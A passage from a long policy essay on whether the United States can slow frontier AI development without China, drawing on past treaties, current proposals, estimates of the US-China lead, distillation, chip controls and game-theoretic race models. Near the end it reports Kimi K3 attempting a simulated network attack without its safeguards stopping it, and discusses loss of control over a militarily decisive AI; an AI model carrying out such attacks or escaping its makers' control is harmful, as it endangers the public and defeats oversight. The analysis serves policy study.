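The protocol told members to consider banning products made with CFCs but not containing them, such as circuit boards cleaned with CFC solvents. In 1993 they decided the ban was not feasible, because customs officers could not tell from a circuit board how the factory had cleaned it. A government that wanted to keep out AI models built too fast would have the same problem, since a finished model doesn't show how quickly its developer is building the next one.

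Ozone was also an easier case because restraint cost so little compared with the danger. In *Of Montreal and Kyoto* (2007), the legal scholar Cass Sunstein cites EPA estimates that carrying out the Montreal Protocol would cost the United States $21 billion. The benefits to Americans would be about $3.6 trillion if every member complied and $1.4 trillion, some 65 times the cost, if America acted alone. Nobody has a comparable estimate for AI that both the Trump administration and its critics would accept.

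Ozone loss took decades, and CFCs had limited military value. Armed forces used them to clean electronics and used related gases called halons to put out fires in tanks and aircraft, but they could switch to substitutes over time. Compliance was also unusually easy to check, because few companies made CFCs and scientists could measure the gases in the air, whereas no instrument can detect a secret AI training run from another continent. In 2018 researchers reported that emissions of one banned CFC were rising, and others later traced much of the rise to eastern China. Emissions fell after the Chinese authorities acted.

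### Bank capital

Bank capital rules spread more quickly. In 1983, after Latin American countries struggled to repay their loans, Congress told American regulators to set minimum levels of capital, the shareholders' money that absorbs a bank's losses. American banks complained that Japanese banks could lend more cheaply because they held less capital. In January 1987, American and British regulators agreed on a common standard, and other governments feared that their banks would lose access to New York and London unless they met it. In the Basel Accord of July 1988, twelve countries accepted a minimum of 8 percent of risk-weighted assets.

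Thomas Oatley and Robert Nabors argue in *Redistributive Cooperation* (1998) that Congress wanted to move some of the cost of safer banking onto foreign banks, especially Japanese ones. In return, the Japanese government obtained a concession that let its banks count part of the unrealised gains on their shareholdings as capital.

Bank capital has no direct military value, and supervisors can inspect a bank's books. Still, regulators watch one another closely. In January 2025 the Bank of England postponed the latest Basel rules until 2027 because it was unclear when the United States would apply them. Britain did adjust its rules in response to an ally, but by delaying them.

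### How far AI resembles these cases

| | Foreign bribery | CFCs | Bank capital |
|---|---|---|---|
| American rule | 1977 | 1978 | 1983 |
| International agreement | 1997 | 1987 | 1988 |
| Years between them | 20 | 9 | 5 |
| What brought others in | Scandals and American pressure | Science, trade measures and money | Access to New York and London |
| Military value | Low, except in arms sales | Low | Almost none |
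| Ease of checking | Poor | Good | Fairly good |

Even five years would be too slow for AI if Amodei is right about how soon the dangers could arrive. But most of the delay in the earlier cases came before other governments wanted an agreement. Once they did, the formal negotiations on bribery and CFCs each took less than a year, and the Basel Accord came 18 months after the Anglo-American proposal. A frightening accident might shorten the wait for an agreement on AI, as the ozone hole probably did for CFCs.

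The difference in military value is harder to overcome. None of these agreements required a government to give up something it thought might decide a war. BAE's case suggests that even a modest security interest can override a rule that a country has already accepted. AI is probably closer to bribery than to CFCs in how easily compliance can be checked, and the bribery treaty took the longest to reach and had the weakest enforcement.

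Lobbying for international rules has also changed. American exporters wanted other countries to ban bribery because their own government already had. Employees of AI companies are asking for international limits before any national limit on the pace of development exists, and many of them are worried about the technology itself. The Decoder reports that one signatory of the July letter, Meta's Dawn Song, bases her case on tests in which AI agents found and exploited real software flaws. Such people may keep pressing for a treaty even if Washington never passes a rule. The companies' support is less certain, since a company without a costly rule at home has less reason to demand one abroad.

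### A pause as an opening offer

On 1 December, Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project published the proposal that makes the most use of these routes. *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026) argues that America should pause AI research and development as soon as possible, to gain time and to show China that it is serious. America should then try very hard to negotiate an international slowdown. If the talks fail and the Chinese government seems determined to race, American companies would resume, but only as fast as they must to avoid losing.

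A pause would be more convincing than a speech because a government that secretly meant to race would be unlikely to give up months of its lead for a bluff. The threat to resume also gives China something to lose by refusing. China could, however, drag out the talks while its companies caught up, just as the rival in the earlier example gets 4 until the law lapses. The trigger is also vague, and American and Chinese officials could disagree for months about whether Beijing was "determined" to race. A fixed date or a measurable test would work better.

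Lifland thinks Amodei puts too much faith in domestic limits. In Lifland's view, making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, far longer than America's lead over China. A national pause would therefore be valuable mainly for how it might influence China.

### Amodei's levels of agreement

Amodei wants American rules and international coordination to proceed together, and in his September essay he ranks several possible agreements by difficulty. According to ABC News, he thinks the most feasible would ban "certain narrow and obviously dangerous uses of AI", such as making biological weapons or helping users make them. It would be harder for America and its adversaries to agree to test models before release for dangers such as cyberattacks, possibly through a global standards body. A speed limit on AI that improves itself would be harder still.

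Governments would give up little under the ban. They generally don't want terrorists to have biological weapons, and a developer can block requests for help making them without slowing its research. But it is hard to check whether governments are obeying a ban on their own conduct. President Nixon renounced biological weapons in 1969 without waiting for the Soviet Union, which led to a treaty against them that both countries signed in 1972. The Soviet Union then secretly expanded its programme.

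Requirements to test models before release are best suited to spreading through trade. A government can keep an untested model off its market, and a developer that wants to sell everywhere has a reason to pass one demanding test instead of several different ones. The European Union's AI Act already applies to foreign companies that sell in the EU. Pre-release testing requirements would still leave a developer free to use an untested model internally.

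The speed limit is the rule that would most slow the race, but it is also the one that market access would do least to spread, because the pace of research is not visible in the product. A foreign state could also keep its most useful models for its own armed forces and never try to export them. A speed limit would therefore have to spread mainly through promises, with some way for each side to check on the other.

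In November, Amodei described this international step as coordination with China "while also holding the line on export controls". Keeping the controls makes sense as a way to protect America's lead, but it leaves Washington with less to offer China. The Montreal Protocol's trade measures worked because a country could escape them by joining. American chip controls give China no reason to slow down if they will stay in place either way. Washington could promise to relax some controls in return for restraint it could verify, but that would reduce the buffer on which Amodei's domestic plan relies.

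### Altman's forum

Altman (2026), in *هكذا يمكن أن نجعل الذكاء الاصطناعي آمناً للجميع*, an article for the Financial Times that the newspaper Al Bayan published in Arabic, proposed an international forum led by the United States. The forum would set safety standards and provide impartial analysis of what AI systems can do and how dangerous they are. Countries would join by committing to its rules, and companies in those countries would undergo regular audits and certification. In return, they would get reliable access to advanced American AI systems.

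The idea for the forum followed a summit in France of the G7 group of large democracies, and Altman suggested that those countries could start it. He hoped that it might also protect developers from commercial pressure to race. He warned that if the world failed to agree on standards, the only option left might be for individual countries to impose strict limits. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* calls the plan "an IAEA for AI", after the International Atomic Energy Agency, and says it would use access to frontier models and markets as leverage.

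This leverage would be strongest over countries that have no frontier developers. A government whose hospitals, banks and armed forces depend on American models might accept many rules to keep them. China has its own models, so it would lose much less by staying out. It could also offer those models to countries that disliked the forum's terms, which would weaken the forum's leverage over them too. Altman's plan could therefore cover most of the world but not China, the country that matters most to the dependence claim.

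The forum's other difficulty is that American companies would have to refuse customers in countries that broke the rules. OpenAI and its competitors would lose sales, and each would be tempted to make exceptions. A domestic law could prevent those exceptions, so the plan needs a national rule to be credible abroad.

OpenAI's next proposal was softer. *OpenAI wants the US to lead global AI standards* (Constantin, 2026) reports that on 21 September the company asked the United States to develop global technical standards with other countries, building on the AI safety institutes that several already have. The standards could cover how to measure AI's part in its own development, when a person has to review automated research, and how to report incidents. They "would not be licenses, mandatory prerelease review, or approval requirements", and each government would decide whether to adopt them.

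*OpenAI calls for global US-led coalition on AI safety* (Ruberry, 2026) notes that OpenAI's proposal came as Washington was making tentative contact with Beijing about a hotline for AI incidents. Two days later, Altman told the United Nations Security Council that no level of catastrophic risk from AI was acceptable, according to *Sam Altman tells UN Security Council OpenAI will slow down* (Stanciuc, 2026).

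Common standards would help governments compare what their developers are doing, and a country could later write them into law or make market access depend on them. Basel began with regulators agreeing on how to measure capital. But it spread because banks feared losing access to important markets, and standards that governments can ignore don't create that fear.

### Singapore's convention

A country without frontier developers can't lead by restraining its own, and a small country has little market access to withhold. Either can still help create a forum where others negotiate. On 26 September 2026, Singapore's foreign minister, Vivian Balakrishnan, told the UN General Assembly that governments should explore all options, including a "UN Framework Convention on AI Safeguards". Garekar (2026) explains in *Singapore proposes a UN framework convention on AI safety* that such a treaty would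 set out broad principles and create institutions, as the UN's climate convention did.

Balakrishnan also suggested a body that could set common technical standards, citing the International Atomic Energy Agency and the International Telecommunication Union. He wanted rigorous tests before deployment, limits on what autonomous systems may do, and ways to intervene when they misbehave. He said any lasting arrangement had to give every state a stake, including those without advanced models. Garekar reports that Turkey's president called for something similar, and that more than 20 countries and the European Union signed a declaration led by Finland and Norway that supports binding international oversight of frontier models.

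Singapore was not asking for a slowdown, so its proposal is closer to Amodei's tests before release than to a limit on the pace of development. Balakrishnan said it was "too late to call for a halt" because of the rivalry between the superpowers and the money at stake for companies. At an Asia Society event, he said he did not believe in "just putting the brakes on AI", according to Prokerala's *Singapore urges UN convention on AI risks* (2026).

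Framework conventions have a mixed record. Governments signed one on the ozone layer in 1985, with no binding limits on CFCs, and added limits two years later in the Montreal Protocol. The United States, the largest consumer of CFCs, had already limited its own use and was pushing other countries to do the same. The climate convention of 1992 led to the Kyoto Protocol in 1997, which set no limits for China and which the United States never ratified. The United States was the largest emitter of greenhouse gases at the time, but it had no such limits of its own and refused to go first.

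## How much time a national lead allows

The dependence claim rests on the premise that a country that restrains its own developers lets foreign rivals catch up or pull ahead. But catching up takes time, so a country with a lead can slow down for a while and stay ahead. How much it can slow down without losing its lead depends on how long the lead is and whether its rivals maintain their pace.

### Spending a lead

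Suppose the leading country is 6 months ahead and cuts its developers to half speed, while its rival carries on as before. The rival gains half a month every month, so it draws level after 12 months. By then the leader has made 6 months of progress instead of 12, a delay of 6 months. If the leader stopped completely, the rival would draw level after 6 months, and the delay would also be 6 months. At nine tenths of full speed, the lead would last five years, but the total delay would still be 6 months.

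If the leader slows to a fraction s of its old speed, the rival needs L/(1 − s) months to close a lead of L months. The leader falls 1 − s of a month behind its old schedule each month, so its total delay when the rival catches up is L months, however sharply it slows. A government that insists on staying 2 months ahead can allow only L − 2 months of delay.

Amodei has proposed that a company wait before using a new model for research. How quickly this would use up a national lead depends on how much each new model speeds up research. If each model made research 20 percent faster, consecutive 90-day waits would set the leader back about 2 months a year, and a 6-month lead over a rival with no such wait would last three years. If each model tripled the speed of research, the waits would set the leader back 8 months a year, and the same lead would last nine months.

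A rival that learns from the leader slows down when the leader does. Let b be the share of the rival's progress that comes from copying, with both developers starting at speed 1. When the leader drops to speed s, the rival drops to 1 − b + bs, and the gap closes by (1 − b)(1 − s) months each month. A lead of L months then allows a total delay of L/(1 − b) months before the rival catches up. With a six-month lead, b at 0.4 and the leader at half speed, the rival falls to 0.8 of its old speed and gains 0.3 of a month every month. It draws level after 20 months, by which time the leader has delayed its own progress by 10 months.

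This arithmetic assumes that capability can be measured on a single scale and that both sides move at steady speeds. It also assumes that copying falls off as soon as the leader slows, which is doubtful, because a rival 6 months behind can still learn from the leader's existing models. Those models would help the rival less as it caught up. If that help shrinks in proportion to the gap, slowing the leader to half speed gives about 12 months of delay and stopping it completely gives only about 8, so a gentle slowdown gives more delay for the same lead.

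AI that speeds up AI research is harder to account for. If the rival follows the leader's path 6 months later, including the acceleration, the lead still allows 6 months of delay, although each of those months contains more progress. But suppose the rival's AI models double the speed of its research while the leader holds itself to half its old pace. The rival then gains a month and a half every month and catches up after 4 months, when the leader has delayed by only 2 months. A waiting period like Amodei's deliberately prevents the leader from accelerating this way, so a government that adopted one would have to watch closely for such acceleration abroad.

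### Measuring the gap

Hassabis estimated in January 2026 that Chinese companies were about six months behind. DeepSeek, Z.ai and Moonshot AI, three leading Chinese developers, have since released much stronger models.

The research group Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into a single index. On that index, Chinese models trailed American ones by an average of 7 months from 2023 to the end of 2025, and the gap ranged from 4 to 14 months. For the first months of 2026, Epoch AI found an average gap of 4 months between the best closed models and the best open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. The strongest open-weight models are mostly Chinese. *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*, published by Tom's Hardware, reports the same figure from Mozilla.

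CAISI, the American government's testing centre, has found somewhat longer gaps. CAISI (2026) put DeepSeek V4 Pro, tested in April, about 8 months behind the frontier. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) judged that model, released in June, similar to OpenAI's GPT-5.2 from December 2025, a gap of about 6 months. DeepSeek's own researchers put their lag at roughly 3 to 6 months in October, according to The News International's *US chip curbs and distillation crackdown slow Chinese AI model rollouts* (2026).

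Much of the disagreement comes from the choice of tests. These are some of the percentage scores that CAISI reported for GLM-5.2 and two American models:

| Test | GLM-5.2 | GPT-5.5 | Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|---|
| School competition mathematics (OTIS AIME) | 98.6 | 100 | 99.5 |
| Graduate-level science (GPQA Diamond) | 91.4 | 95.5 | 92.9 |
| Rewriting programs in another language (PortBench) | 41.7 | 78.0 | 80.1 |
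| Exploiting software flaws (ExploitBench) | 21.4 | 40.7 | 57.2 |

The mathematics and science tests are too easy to show differences between the models. PortBench is hard, and its questions are private, so developers can't train on them. The American models scored nearly twice as high on it. An average based mostly on easy public tests will therefore understate the gap.

Scores also don't convert neatly into months. CAISI placed GLM-5.2 level with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 on hacking, and that model was only four months older. Yet GLM-5.2 scored well under half as much as Mythos Preview on ExploitBench, because American models had improved so much in a few months. Leaderboard percentages are even less informative. Stanford's AI Index put the US-China gap at 2.7 percent in April, according to The Next Web's *Stanford's AI Index finds China has nearly closed the performance gap* (2026).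 In October, China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) called a gap of around 3 percent the lowest on record. Neither percentage measures how long Chinese developers would need to catch up.

The gap also depends on the date of the comparison, because it shrinks when a strong Chinese model comes out and grows with the next American one. *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models* (2026), from the Special Competitive Studies Project, an American think tank, charts this pattern. On Epoch's index, the gap fell from about 26 points in September 2023 to 3 in January 2025, when DeepSeek released R1, and had risen to about 9 by November.

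Moonshot's Kimi K3 set off the same argument in July 2026. It ranked above Claude Opus 4.8 in a popular text comparison, and Axios reported the result under the title *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026). On the 35 benchmarks Moonshot chose to publish, K3 beat Opus 4.8 on 30 but beat Anthropic's stronger Claude Fable 5 on only 12, according to scaling01's *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (2026). The British and American testing institutes then tested K3 on a simulated 32-step attack on a company network. K3 reached step 17 on average, while the best American models reached step 28.5, according to UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026).

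CAISI is part of a government that wants to be ahead, but its results still deserve more weight than the developers' own because it uses some private tests and checked its setup by reproducing two of Z.ai's scores. A lead of 4 to 8 months seems a fair estimate for released models. The true lead could be longer or shorter, since companies on both sides use models internally before releasing them.

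### Training on a rival's outputs

A government needs to know the size of its lead today, but *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question* (tilmanr and Schaeffer, 2026) argues that it matters more how large the gap would be if America slowed down. The paper divides Chinese capability into a homegrown part, which comes from China's own chips, researchers and data, and a part that comes from America through smuggled chips, espionage, distillation and the use of American models as research assistants.

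Distillation is the best-documented of these. AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026) describes a team at Shanghai Jiao Tong University that selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 model, turned them into 10,750 examples in two languages and used them to improve a model from Alibaba. The team can train on these examples as often as it likes without repeating the expensive reasoning that produced the original answers.

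Distillation now happens on a very large scale. Anthropic said in February that three Chinese companies had used more than 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold over 16 million exchanges with Claude, as Just Security reports. By September it had intercepted nearly 200 million exchanges that it linked to suspected distillation. Chinese developers also seem to copy new models quickly. Deccan Chronicle's *DeepSeek, Moonshot Used OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra To Train Latest Models* (2026) says that the models DeepSeek and Moonshot released in October benefited from distilling GPT-6 Astra.

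People disagree about how much of China's progress distillation explains. Three American security agencies said in September that distillation was the core of the companies' development strategy, according to CyberScoop. China's foreign ministry called the accusations "groundless". An American official told Reuters that distillation was the main reason the gap had narrowed, while two people familiar with the Chinese developers' work said it was one factor alongside better engineering, algorithms and data. SCSP, which wants stronger action against distillation, concedes that benchmarks can't separate copied gains from homegrown ones.

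DeepSeek's internal estimate allows a rough guess at b. Its researchers thought that their lag could grow from 3 to 6 months to 9 if they lost all access to distillation. From the middle of that range, the lag would grow by 4.5 months. If that took a year, distillation would account for nearly 40 percent of DeepSeek's progress, and if it took two years, for nearly 20 percent. The estimate reached the press second-hand and covers one company, so b could easily lie outside this range. With the measured lead, it gives the following delays, in months:

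| Lead | b = 0 | b = 0.2 | b = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 4 | 5 | 6.7 |
| 6 months | 6 | 7.5 | 10 |
| 8 months | 8 | 10 | 13.3 |

America could therefore delay its own developers by between 5 months and a little over a year before China caught up. The longest delay in that range just reaches the low end of the extra year or two that Amodei wants, and is far short of the 51 months in Gan's model.

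Blocking distillation could extend this a good deal. If b is 0.4 and American companies cut off all copying, Chinese developers fall to 0.6 of their old speed whatever America does. American developers could then also slow to 0.6 without losing any of their lead. If they slowed to half speed, a 6-month lead would last five years and allow 30 months of delay. That is surely too optimistic, because nobody can stop all copying and Chinese companies would work harder on their own methods. But partial blocking already seems to work. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) reports that Z.ai missed its planned November release of GLM-5.5, its next flagship, partly because of better safeguards against distillation.

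### Open-weight models

When an American company publishes a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, every foreign rival can keep them permanently. A national rule could forbid this for the most capable models, but it could not stop Chinese companies from publishing theirs. Chinese releases now give away more capability than American ones, since CAISI thought GLM-5.2 was probably the strongest open-weight model in the world when it came out.

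Chinese open-weight models weaken a rule that controls what American companies release. If the government holds back an American model because it is good at hacking, attackers may be able to download a Chinese model with similar skills some months later. Kimi K3, one such model, completed a whole simulated network attack in one of ten attempts, and its safeguards did not stop it from trying. Anyone who runs such a model on their own computers can also remove the safeguards.

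American customers can also switch to Chinese models. Ameya Kanitkar, whose company measures how businesses use AI, told Fortune that Chinese models handle about 75 percent of the engineering tasks the company tracks "reasonably well" at a fifth of the cost (Osmonbekov, 2026, *Chinese AI labs are tightening the gap with the US*). The longer American models went without improving, the more customers would find the Chinese ones good enough, and their money would help Chinese companies advance faster.

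CAISI could test GLM-5.2 on its own servers because Z.ai had published the weights. As long as Chinese companies keep publishing weights, Washington can measure roughly how much of its lead is left, but it would have to guess if they stopped. With that measurement, it could write a rule that loosens when the gap falls below a certain size.

### Chips sold, smuggled and rented

Legal chip sales are the easiest leak for governments to close, but they don't always want to. In December 2025 Trump said that Nvidia could sell its H200 chips to approved customers in China if the American government got 25 percent of the revenue. A government that slows its own developers while allowing chip sales to their rivals shortens its lead by holding back the former and helping the latter.

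Smuggling is harder to judge because prosecutions and investigations show that it happens but don't include smugglers who go undetected. *U.S. Tightens AI Chip Access Rules as Lawmakers Probe Megaspeed Case* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that in November, House Democrats asked for records on whether officials had mishandled an investigation into Megaspeed, a Singapore case involving Nvidia chips.

Until recently, Chinese companies had less need to smuggle chips, because they could rent the same ones in other countries. The Commerce Department moved to restrict this on 19 November 2026. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), exporters now need a licence for advanced chips if they know that a data centre anywhere in the world will use them to provide large amounts of computing power to companies headquartered in China. The threshold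 is roughly equal to 750 Nvidia H100 chips, and linked data centres count together. The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, with an exception for American companies.

The effects began within days. Moonshot cancelled a $150 million deal to use Nvidia chips in Indonesia, and Asian data centres started looking for American clients to replace Chinese ones. By late November, the rent for one of Nvidia's best chips had fallen 7 percent since the end of October, though demand may have weakened for other reasons too. Limiting the pace of American development could also lower prices. If American companies needed fewer chips, suppliers would look for other buyers, and without export controls some of those buyers would be Chinese.

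### Moving abroad

An American developer might try to escape a national rule by training its models in another country. Chip controls show how well this can work. The American government began restricting advanced chips for China in October 2022 and took four years to write a rule against renting them abroad.

The November rule applies to companies with headquarters or a parent company in China, wherever their computers are. A limit on American developers could likewise apply wherever they train their models, so that a company in California could not avoid it by training in Malaysia.

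The company would then have to move its headquarters. Small companies do this. Manus, a maker of AI agents founded in China, moved to Singapore in 2025. A frontier developer would have to move thousands of employees and find a country willing to offend the American government. It would also lose the exception for American companies, so it would need a licence to install advanced chips in Singapore or Malaysia. Individual researchers could leave more easily and take their knowledge with them, but they would need a foreign employer with enough chips to use it. As long as America and its allies control the supply of those chips, relocation looks like a much smaller problem than distillation.

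### Whether chip controls lengthen the lead

Chip controls slow a rival without its consent, which is why they appealed to Amodei at Davos. Gan assumes that four times as much computing power doubles the speed of research. On that assumption, controls that halved the computing power of Chinese developers would slow them to 71 percent of their old speed. If American developers worked at half speed, Chinese developers would then need 29 months to close a 6-month lead instead of 12, and the delay America could accept before losing its lead would rise from 6 months to more than 14. The controls would have to remove three quarters of China's computing power for America to work at half speed indefinitely and keep its lead.

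Chinese companies seem short of chips. Moonshot expects the interval between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or longer if it loses all its overseas computing power. Its progress would not necessarily halve, since each release might be a bigger improvement, but the forecast suggests that one of China's best developers relies heavily on overseas chips.

The main argument against the controls is that Chinese companies responded to scarcity by learning to do more with less. Brendan Burke, an analyst at the research firm Futurum Group, told Osmonbekov that these companies had cut the calculations in one of the most computationally demanding parts of a language model by a factor of about ten. The controls also pushed Chinese companies towards chips from Huawei, which could eventually leave America with nothing to withhold. Distillation also helps Chinese developers get around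 the shortage by letting them benefit from computing power that American companies paid for.

The gap on Epoch's index has shrunk considerably since 2023, with controls in place throughout, but this is weaker evidence against the controls than it looks. Nobody knows how small the gap would be if China had been able to buy as many chips as it wanted, and for most of that time its companies could rent them abroad. Efficient methods don't cancel the advantage of having more chips, because American companies can adopt the methods that Chinese companies publish.

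Controls have probably delayed Chinese developers by some months, and could delay them further now that renting is harder. They work better alongside safeguards against distillation, since a company that loses one substitute for chips will rely more on the other. But data centres that already serve Chinese companies have 90 days to obtain a licence, so the November rule will take time to have its full effect. Moonshot's release schedule will be an early test of the controls. Kimi K3 came out in July 2026, and at the company's usual pace its successor is due in January 2027.

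## Whether states are trapped in a race as companies are

The United States might be able to delay its developers by some months without China's help because it is ahead, but a longer slowdown would need Chinese restraint too. The dependence claim rules out such restraint by assuming that states face the same payoffs as the companies in the original payoff table. States differ from companies in several ways, though not all of these differences weaken the trap.

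### How the two races differ

Almost all frontier developers are American or Chinese, so a deal between states needs two main parties, while a deal between companies needs at least half a dozen. A company may also fail before its rivals can punish it for cheating, whereas the American and Chinese governments expect to deal with each other for decades, over trade and Taiwan as well as AI. Their leaders may not look that far ahead, though, since an American administration is never more than four years from a presidential election.

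A government also bears more of the cost of a catastrophe. A company worth $1 trillion can lose at most $1 trillion, even if its model does $10 trillion of damage, but the government of the country where the damage happens has to deal with all of it.

Military stakes, however, give states a stronger reason to race than companies have, because a state that loses may fear for its independence and not just its sales. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) describes an intense security dilemma, in which each country's efforts to protect itself make the other feel less safe. A state can also respond to a rival's progress with sabotage or war.

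### When losing is as bad as a disaster

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams competing to build the first powerful AI, and many later models start from it. Each team has a capability, drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a level of safety, s, between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety wins. Its AI works safely with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. A team gets 1 if it wins safely, 1 − e if another team wins safely, where e is its enmity towards the winner, and 0 if there is a disaster.

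Suppose none of the n teams knows its own capability or any other team's. If a team cuts its safety by a small amount x, its chance of winning rises by x/μ, and winning is worth es more than losing. The cut also adds x to the risk of disaster in the 1/n of cases where the team would have won anyway. The gain and the loss balance when es/μ = 1/n, so every team chooses s = μ/(en), or full safety if that exceeds 1.

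With μ and enmity (e) both at 1, five teams choose a safety level of 0.2, and the chance of disaster is 80 percent. With two teams the chance is 50 percent, and they would choose full safety if their enmity were 0.5. A race between two states is therefore safer than one between five equally hostile companies, but it loses that advantage once the states are two and a half times as hostile as the companies.

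This result arises because, at an enmity of 1, a team considers a disaster no worse than a rival's safe win, so it has no reason to be careful if it expects to lose. Armstrong and colleagues also found that the race is more dangerous when teams know each other's capabilities. With two teams, and μ and e still at 1, this knowledge raises the chance of disaster from 50 to 67 percent, because a leader with a close rival cuts safety to stay ahead.

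Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026) get a prisoner's dilemma in *Some Simple Economics of AGI* by assuming that states care about relative capability. In their model, a state's payoff is its own capability minus ψ times its rival's. Each state then puts as little effort as possible into alignment, the work of making AI pursue the goals its developers intend.

A hypothetical example shows why relative capability matters so much. Suppose that racing adds 3 to a state's capability but causes accidents that reduce both states' capability by 4. A state that cares only about its own capability (ψ = 0) won't race, because racing would leave it 1 worse off. If ψ is 0.5 for both states, each counts its rival's loss of 4 as a gain of 2, so racing leaves it 1 better off. Both then race, and each ends up with 5 less capability and a payoff 2.5 lower. A state gains by racing whenever its ψ is above 0.25.

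So a government that cares about its standing relative to other countries gives somewhat less weight to a disaster that would also hurt its rivals, as the second premise of the dependence claim requires. But this describes competition over growth or armies better than a race that could kill everyone, since no country would have any standing if everyone died.

### When a catastrophe is worse than losing

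Other models allow for a catastrophe that is worse than losing the race. *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) compares the advantage of being first with the perceived downside of haste. Countries tend to race if the advantage is larger; if the downside is larger, they may still race, but cooperation becomes more stable. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) similarly finds that risks that accumulate during the race could create conditions for cooperation.

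*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) calculates how bad a catastrophe has to be before a state prefers a moratorium on superintelligence. Two states each choose to pause or race, and a state that pauses can still win. The winner causes a catastrophe 15 percent of the time if it raced and never if it paused. A safe win is worth 1 to the winner and, in the harshest case, 0 to its rival. Both states lose C in a catastrophe.

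If two evenly matched states both pause, each has an even chance of winning and so gets 0.5. If one of them races instead, its chance of coming first rises to 82 percent, and it gets 0.82 × (0.85 − 0.15C). That is less than 0.5 once C is above about 1.6. A state therefore keeps to a mutual pause if a catastrophe is more than 1.6 times as bad as a safe win is good. The same formulas give these thresholds for C in other cases:

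| State | Pauses if its rival pauses | Pauses even if its rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Evenly matched, winner takes all | 1.6 | 8.9 |
| Evenly matched, loser keeps 30% of the prize | 0.8 | 5.9 |
| Evenly matched, twice the technological uncertainty | 0.8 | 2.2 |
| Leader with an 88% chance if both do the same | Any C | 1.4 |
| Its follower | 3.6 | 16.4 |

Evenly matched states are in an assurance game when C is between the two figures in their row. Both race if C is below the lower figure and pause if it is above the higher one.

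If C is between 1.4 and 3.6, the leader in the table pauses while the follower races, although pausing cuts the leader's chance of winning from 88 to 62 percent. Roussel and colleagues call this case "Subversion". It contradicts the strict form of the dependence claim, because the leader holds back without any promise from its rival.

The threshold of 1.6 depends on the 15 percent risk, which Roussel and colleagues base on surveys of AI researchers. At that risk, the threshold looks easy to pass if a catastrophe could mean extinction. But a government that put the risk at 1 percent, and expected the same head start from racing, would keep to a mutual pause only if C were above about 38. Governments that agree about how bad extinction would be could therefore disagree about a moratorium because they estimate the risk differently.

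Roussel and colleagues cite opinion polls, the 2023 summit at Bletchley Park and President Biden's executive order on AI as evidence that governments increasingly see the danger. Trump has since revoked that order, so the trend is clearer among the public than in the US government. The model also treats each country as one rational actor that decides once, which leaves out elections and retaliation.

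*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) tries to show that the assumptions behind the case for racing are also reasons not to race. Those assumptions are that the first state to build superintelligence gains a decisive military advantage, and that states mainly want to survive. If both are true, the paper argues, a rival has good reason to attack the project before it is finished, perhaps with cyberattacks or conventional strikes on data centres. An AI able to defeat a superpower's armed forces would also threaten the country that built it if its makers lost control of it. Even if they kept control, the few people who commanded it could overturn democracy at home.

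A state has to survive all three dangers to win. With an 80 percent chance of surviving each, it would succeed only 51 percent of the time, even if it were certain to finish first. Katzke and Futerman conclude that states face an assurance game, which they call a trust dilemma.

This reply is strong against anyone who accepts both assumptions, but weaker against someone who wants faster AI development for economic growth or ordinary military advantage. Katzke and Futerman accept that a country can pursue a general technological lead without racing to superintelligence. They also expect inspections to work because a superintelligence project would be easy to distinguish from civilian AI. That is doubtful when the companies that train the strongest models also sell them to the public.

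### How long an agreement could last

Two governments that both prefer a pause still have to worry about secret development. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, applies the earlier 18-month takeoff period to a leading country and a follower six months behind. The follower initially gets 81 percent of its progress from the leader. If the leader stopped, the follower would need 12 months to catch up, because it would have less to learn from the leader as the gap closed.

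If both countries race, the chance of a global catastrophe is 80 percent. If the leader alone pauses for 12 months and continues its safety research, the chance falls to 29 percent. If both pause for 12 months, it falls to 27 percent. Restraint by China, the follower, would thus add little in the first year, but it matters more in a longer pause because China would overtake a leader that paused alone for more than 12 months. A mutual pause of 24 months lowers the chance to 7 percent, and one of 36 months lowers it to 2.3 percent.

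These figures apply if the danger ends everywhere once the first country completes the takeoff. If the follower's AI stays dangerous until the follower completes its own takeoff, the chance of catastrophe is 94 percent with the leader's 12-month pause and still 79 percent with the 24-month mutual pause.

In Gan's model, some domestic rules raise the global risk if the follower keeps racing. One such rule makes researchers use models that are some months old, much as Amodei's waiting period would. It lowers the risk posed by the leader's own AI from 75 to 68 percent, but raises the global risk from 80 to 87 percent. The rule slows the leader most near the end, when the follower can catch up at a dangerous stage. A rule that spreads the delay over the whole period works better. If the leader uses 5 percent of its computing power for capability research and 25 percent for safety throughout,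 the global risk falls to 41 percent.

To find what would make a mutual pause hold, Gan assigns each country a payoff of 2.5 if both comply and 1.0 if both race. If one country secretly advances without being caught, it gets 3.2 and the country that waits gets 0.6. Without inspections, this is a prisoner's dilemma. With inspections, a country that discovers a breach in time restarts its own programme, and both end up with 1.0. If p is the chance of such a discovery, the expected payoff from cheating is 3.2 − 2.2p, so complying is the better choice when p is at least 32 percent.

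Inspectors have to expose a breach before the follower catches up with the paused leader. If they expose a breach at a rate of m per month and the follower needs w months to catch up, the chance that they expose it in time is 1 − e^(−mw), which reaches 32 percent when mw is 0.383. At the start of the pause w is 12 months, so m has to be only 0.032, and inspectors would take 31 months on average to expose a breach.

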